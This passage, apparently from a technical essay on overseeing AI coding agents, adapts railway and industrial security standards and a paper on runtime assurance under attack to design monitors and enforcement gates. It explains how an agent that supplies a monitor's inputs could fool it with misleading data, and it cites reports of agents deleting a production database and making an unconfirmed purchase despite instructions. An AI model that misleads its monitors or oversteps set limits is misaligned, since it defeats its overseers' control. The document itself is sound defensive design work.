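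The agent is a receiver when its language model reads a warning, or when the code that checks the verdict runs under its control. The standard's defences don't affect a model that receives a valid warning and carries on. The railway committee avoided this problem by requiring designers to implement the defences entirely within safety-related equipment, with a possible exception for some cryptographic arrangements. A check inside a program that the agent can modify doesn't meet this requirement, however good its algorithm. Yen and colleagues point out that industrial safety protocols also assume trusted endpoints.

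### When false measurements replace random errors

Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, gives the source role a mathematical treatment, although the system is a mobile phone network and not a software agent. A machine-learning program distributes load among radio cells. A monitor hands control to a simpler, verified fallback program when the load approaches a limit, an arrangement that engineers call runtime assurance. Many of the monitor's measurements come from handsets, which an attacker may own. The model has two equations:

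x(k + 1) = A · x(k) + B · u(k) + w(k)

y(k) = C · x(k) + v(k) + a(k)

- x(k) is how far each cell's load is from its target at step k. The safe limit is 1.
- u(k) is the controller's action, and w(k) is an outside disturbance.
- y(k) is what the monitor receives, including random noise v(k).
- a(k) is what the attacker adds, on at most q measurement channels.
- A, B and C are known matrices. They describe how load spreads, what the actions do and what each channel measures.

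The attacker can also influence the learned controller. Al-Eryani assumes no noise, an instant reaction and a monitor that intervenes only once the load has passed a trigger level. Under these assumptions, the monitor keeps the load safe against every attack on q channels if and only if it could still calculate the loads after losing any 2q channels.

Three thermometers in one tank illustrate the factor of two. If at most one gives a false reading, at least two will agree on the true temperature. With only two thermometers, if one reads 20 °C and the other 90 °C, no algorithm can determine which is right.

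The monitor only has to determine whether the system is within its limit, so it doesn't always need to know every load. In a simulated network of six cells, setting the limit for the total load instead of for each cell raised the tolerable number of false channels from one to three.

Engineers can use the rate of random measurement errors to calculate how often the monitor will be wrong. But if an attacker falsifies more channels than the monitor can tolerate, a safe and an unsafe state can produce identical measurements, which less noise or more computing power can't distinguish. According to Al-Eryani, this changes the failure "from a rate into a discontinuity". The argument resembles the one about operator commands that are safe in one machine state and dangerous in another, except that here an attacker makes the two cases look alike.

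How much damage this does depends on the monitor's caution. Al-Eryani simulated the same attack against several monitors.

| Monitor's rule | Highest load deviation (safe limit 1) | Fallback takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Accept one possible state, which the attacker can choose | 52.9 | never |
| Use the best fit to all measurements | 0.770 | step 14 |
| Switch if any possible state has passed the trigger level | 0.580 | step 13 |
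| Switch as soon as the possible states disagree | 0.228 | step 5 |

The best-fit rule, which Al-Eryani describes as current practice, survived this attack but has no guarantee against others. The third rule guarantees that the monitor won't overlook a dangerous load, as long as the true state is among those the monitor considers possible. The attacker can still force the network into fallback by driving the load up to the trigger level. For a cautious monitor, the discontinuity therefore reduces availability but not safety, much as when a train stops because messages fail to arrive.

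Measurements that the attacker can't falsify can greatly increase the number of false channels a monitor can tolerate. With two trusted counters inside the base stations, the six-cell network tolerated one false handset channel. With three, the monitor could work out every load from the trusted counters alone, so all six channels could be false.

A monitor that reads only messages from agents has no trusted channel, and Al-Eryani shows that it can't tolerate even one false channel. In a simulation with five agents, a monitor scored how well their reports agreed. Although the load left the safe range, no agent's trust score fell below 0.48, because all the agents had reasoned correctly from misleading data. When only one agent was wrong, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. Monitor-2 has the same weakness if it reads only the coding agent's account of its own work, and a second agent that relies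 on the same files adds little protection.

The result assumes linear equations, a fixed set of false channels and an attacker who knows the system exactly. When the attacker's model of the system was wrong by 1 per cent, the attack became detectable in 92 per cent of simulated cases. The proof that the attack succeeds also requires that the controller can reach the hidden unsafe state, which it couldn't do in 5 of 14 configurations. With random noise, even enough honest channels no longer give complete certainty. Most of the figures come from one small simulated network, and Al-Eryani had not yet released the code.

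Nobody can write comparable matrices for a software repository, so designers can't calculate how many false inputs monitor-2 would tolerate. They can still remove everything the agent wrote from monitor-2's input and test whether a safe deletion looks different from an unsafe one. Trusted software doesn't fully solve the problem, because it may accurately report conditions that the agent created. For example, a test report can be accurate even though the agent wrote the tests.

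### Whether an attack can have a probability

In *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*, Braband (2017) argues that probability doesn't really apply to IT security. Past experience is a poor guide because discovering one new weakness can change the risk immediately. Targeted attacks don't occur at random, and the weaknesses they exploit are systematic faults. Subjective estimates are also difficult to defend when a railway needs a safety authority's approval.

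Rough scores don't solve this. Braband examines a draft of IEC 62443-3-2, an industrial security standard, that failed its vote. The draft rated likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two scores. An "unlikely" event (2) with a "major" impact (4) scored 8 and needed security level 1, while a "possible" event (3) with a "moderate" impact (3) scored 9 and needed level 2. But the scores only rank the categories, so multiplying them has no defined meaning.

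*The Notion of Security Risk* illustrates the problem with a device that cuts off the electricity when current leaks. Engineers might assume from experience that it malfunctions once a year. An intruder who can reprogram it could cause the same malfunction the day after each repair, or 365 times as often. The chapter proposes grading security risks by what is possible: whether anyone knows of the weakness, whether an exploit for it exists, and whether an attacker can introduce that exploit into the system.

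Some researchers do assign probabilities. *Cyber LOPA* (2020), which presents a method for setting safety requirements for systems under threat of attack, calls such calculations "debatable" because statistics are lacking. It found the results acceptably stable for small attack probabilities, but only if the error in those probabilities was around one in 1,000. *Dynamic Causal Attack Graph based Cyber-security Risk Assessment Framework for CTCS System* (2025), on Chinese train control, assumes its probabilities, such as 0.01 for the spread of an attack through a gateway. Engineers can use these figures to compare designs, but not to demonstrate a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour.

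Braband's objection is somewhat weaker for AI agents. Nobody can put the same human attacker in the same situation a thousand times, but developers can do this with an agent and count how often it tries to get around a limit. This gives an observed frequency for one model with one set of instructions and tools. The frequency may no longer apply if any of these changes, and it is a good guide to deployment only if the agent behaves the same way there as in the test.

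Braband favours designing against a realistic type of attacker. A German railway guideline he describes scores the attacker's resources and know-how. An attacker with knowledge of the specific system and medium resources leads to security level 3 out of 4. The guideline lowers the level by one if the attacker needs access to the site, if the operator can trace the attack, or if the attack has little effect on safety.

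A coding agent plausibly has system-specific knowledge, since it works in the company's repositories. The reduction for site access shouldn't apply, because the agent already runs inside the system. The reduction for traceability is also doubtful, because there is little reason to expect a log of tool calls to deter an agent as the prospect of being caught may deter a person. Level 3 therefore seems a sensible starting point. Designers who rule out hostile behaviour would still need level 1, which covers casual or unintended violations. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) rejects level 0, meaning no protection, for any safety-related system.

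### Ordinary faults and the cost of suspicion

Ordinary faults may still cause most failures of monitor messages. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had improved reliability only slightly. Their measures included whether an agent got the same result on repeated runs and whether it coped with tool failures and reworded instructions. They excluded adversarial attacks, so their results can't show whether attacks or ordinary faults cause more failures, but agents evidently fail often without being attacked.

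Agents have also acted against explicit limits. Rabanser and colleagues cite reports that Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and that OpenAI's web agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Their brief account doesn't show whether the agents overlooked the limits or worked around them.

Experience with outside attackers doesn't settle the matter either. Braband noted in 2017 that most attacks on railways had interrupted service without endangering anyone. Doebbert and colleagues expect attackers who want to disrupt a wireless factory network to choose methods that don't affect safety, because these are easier. An agent with an interest in finishing its task has the opposite incentive, because it would gain by avoiding an interruption.

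Treating every irregularity as hostile stops agents too often. If gate-7 enters the safe state after every gap, a random loss of one message in a million stops each agent about once every 19 days. A company with 10,000 agents would have about 530 stops a day, almost all of them unnecessary. At a loss rate of one in 10,000, each agent would stop about five times a day, and its operators might well switch off the rule.

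The more lenient gate-7, which requests the session's current state after a gap in messages, is less disruptive. If it also halts any running jobs when no valid answer arrives within the time-out, an agent that caused the gap gains at most a few seconds.

Designers can use random-fault rates for the parts of the system that the agent can't influence and assume the worst for the rest. The industrial formula for masquerade, for instance, uses the chances that an accidental message has the right identifier, sequence number and check value. If the agent can read the channel and the check value is an unkeyed CRC, designers should set all three chances to 1. If the check value is a 128-bit MAC, the chance of guessing it remains negligible as long as the agent can't get the key.

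### Checks outside the agent's reach

The strongest practical reply is to put the checks and the enforcement where the agent can't change them. For example, the Safe IO Cell that Yen and colleagues designed for robots works without the control software. For the coding agent, gate-7 could run on another machine and hold the only credentials for the production systems. Its program and settings should come from a repository that the agent can't modify.

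This works well against an agent that participates in the channel or receives the message. It removes the influence that the argument about incentives depends on, so the effect of training matters much less. It also protects against bugs and forgotten instructions without anyone having to work out the agent's motives. It is fairly easy to test, because developers can check whether the agent's account can read the key, write to the verdict queue or change gate-7, and repeat the check whenever they give the agent a new tool or permission.

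However well designers protect gate-7, it will still carry out a PERMIT that monitor-2 issued on the basis of misleading information from the agent. Monitor-2 therefore also needs facts that the agent can't influence, as does any person who has to decide on a HOLD. The software should show that person the exact call and the independently measured state before the agent's explanation.

The enforcement point must also be able to stop what it has allowed. Al-Eryani simulated an attacker who placed genuine extra load on one cell without forging anything. The monitor received correct measurements and switched to the fallback as intended. The fallback kept the network safe with two additional sessions per period but was too weak to do so with five. Gate-7 has a similar limit if it can end a process on its own machine but can't cancel a job at an outside service. A call that starts such a job needs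 a PERMIT in advance, preferably with a limit on cost or running time that the service enforces.
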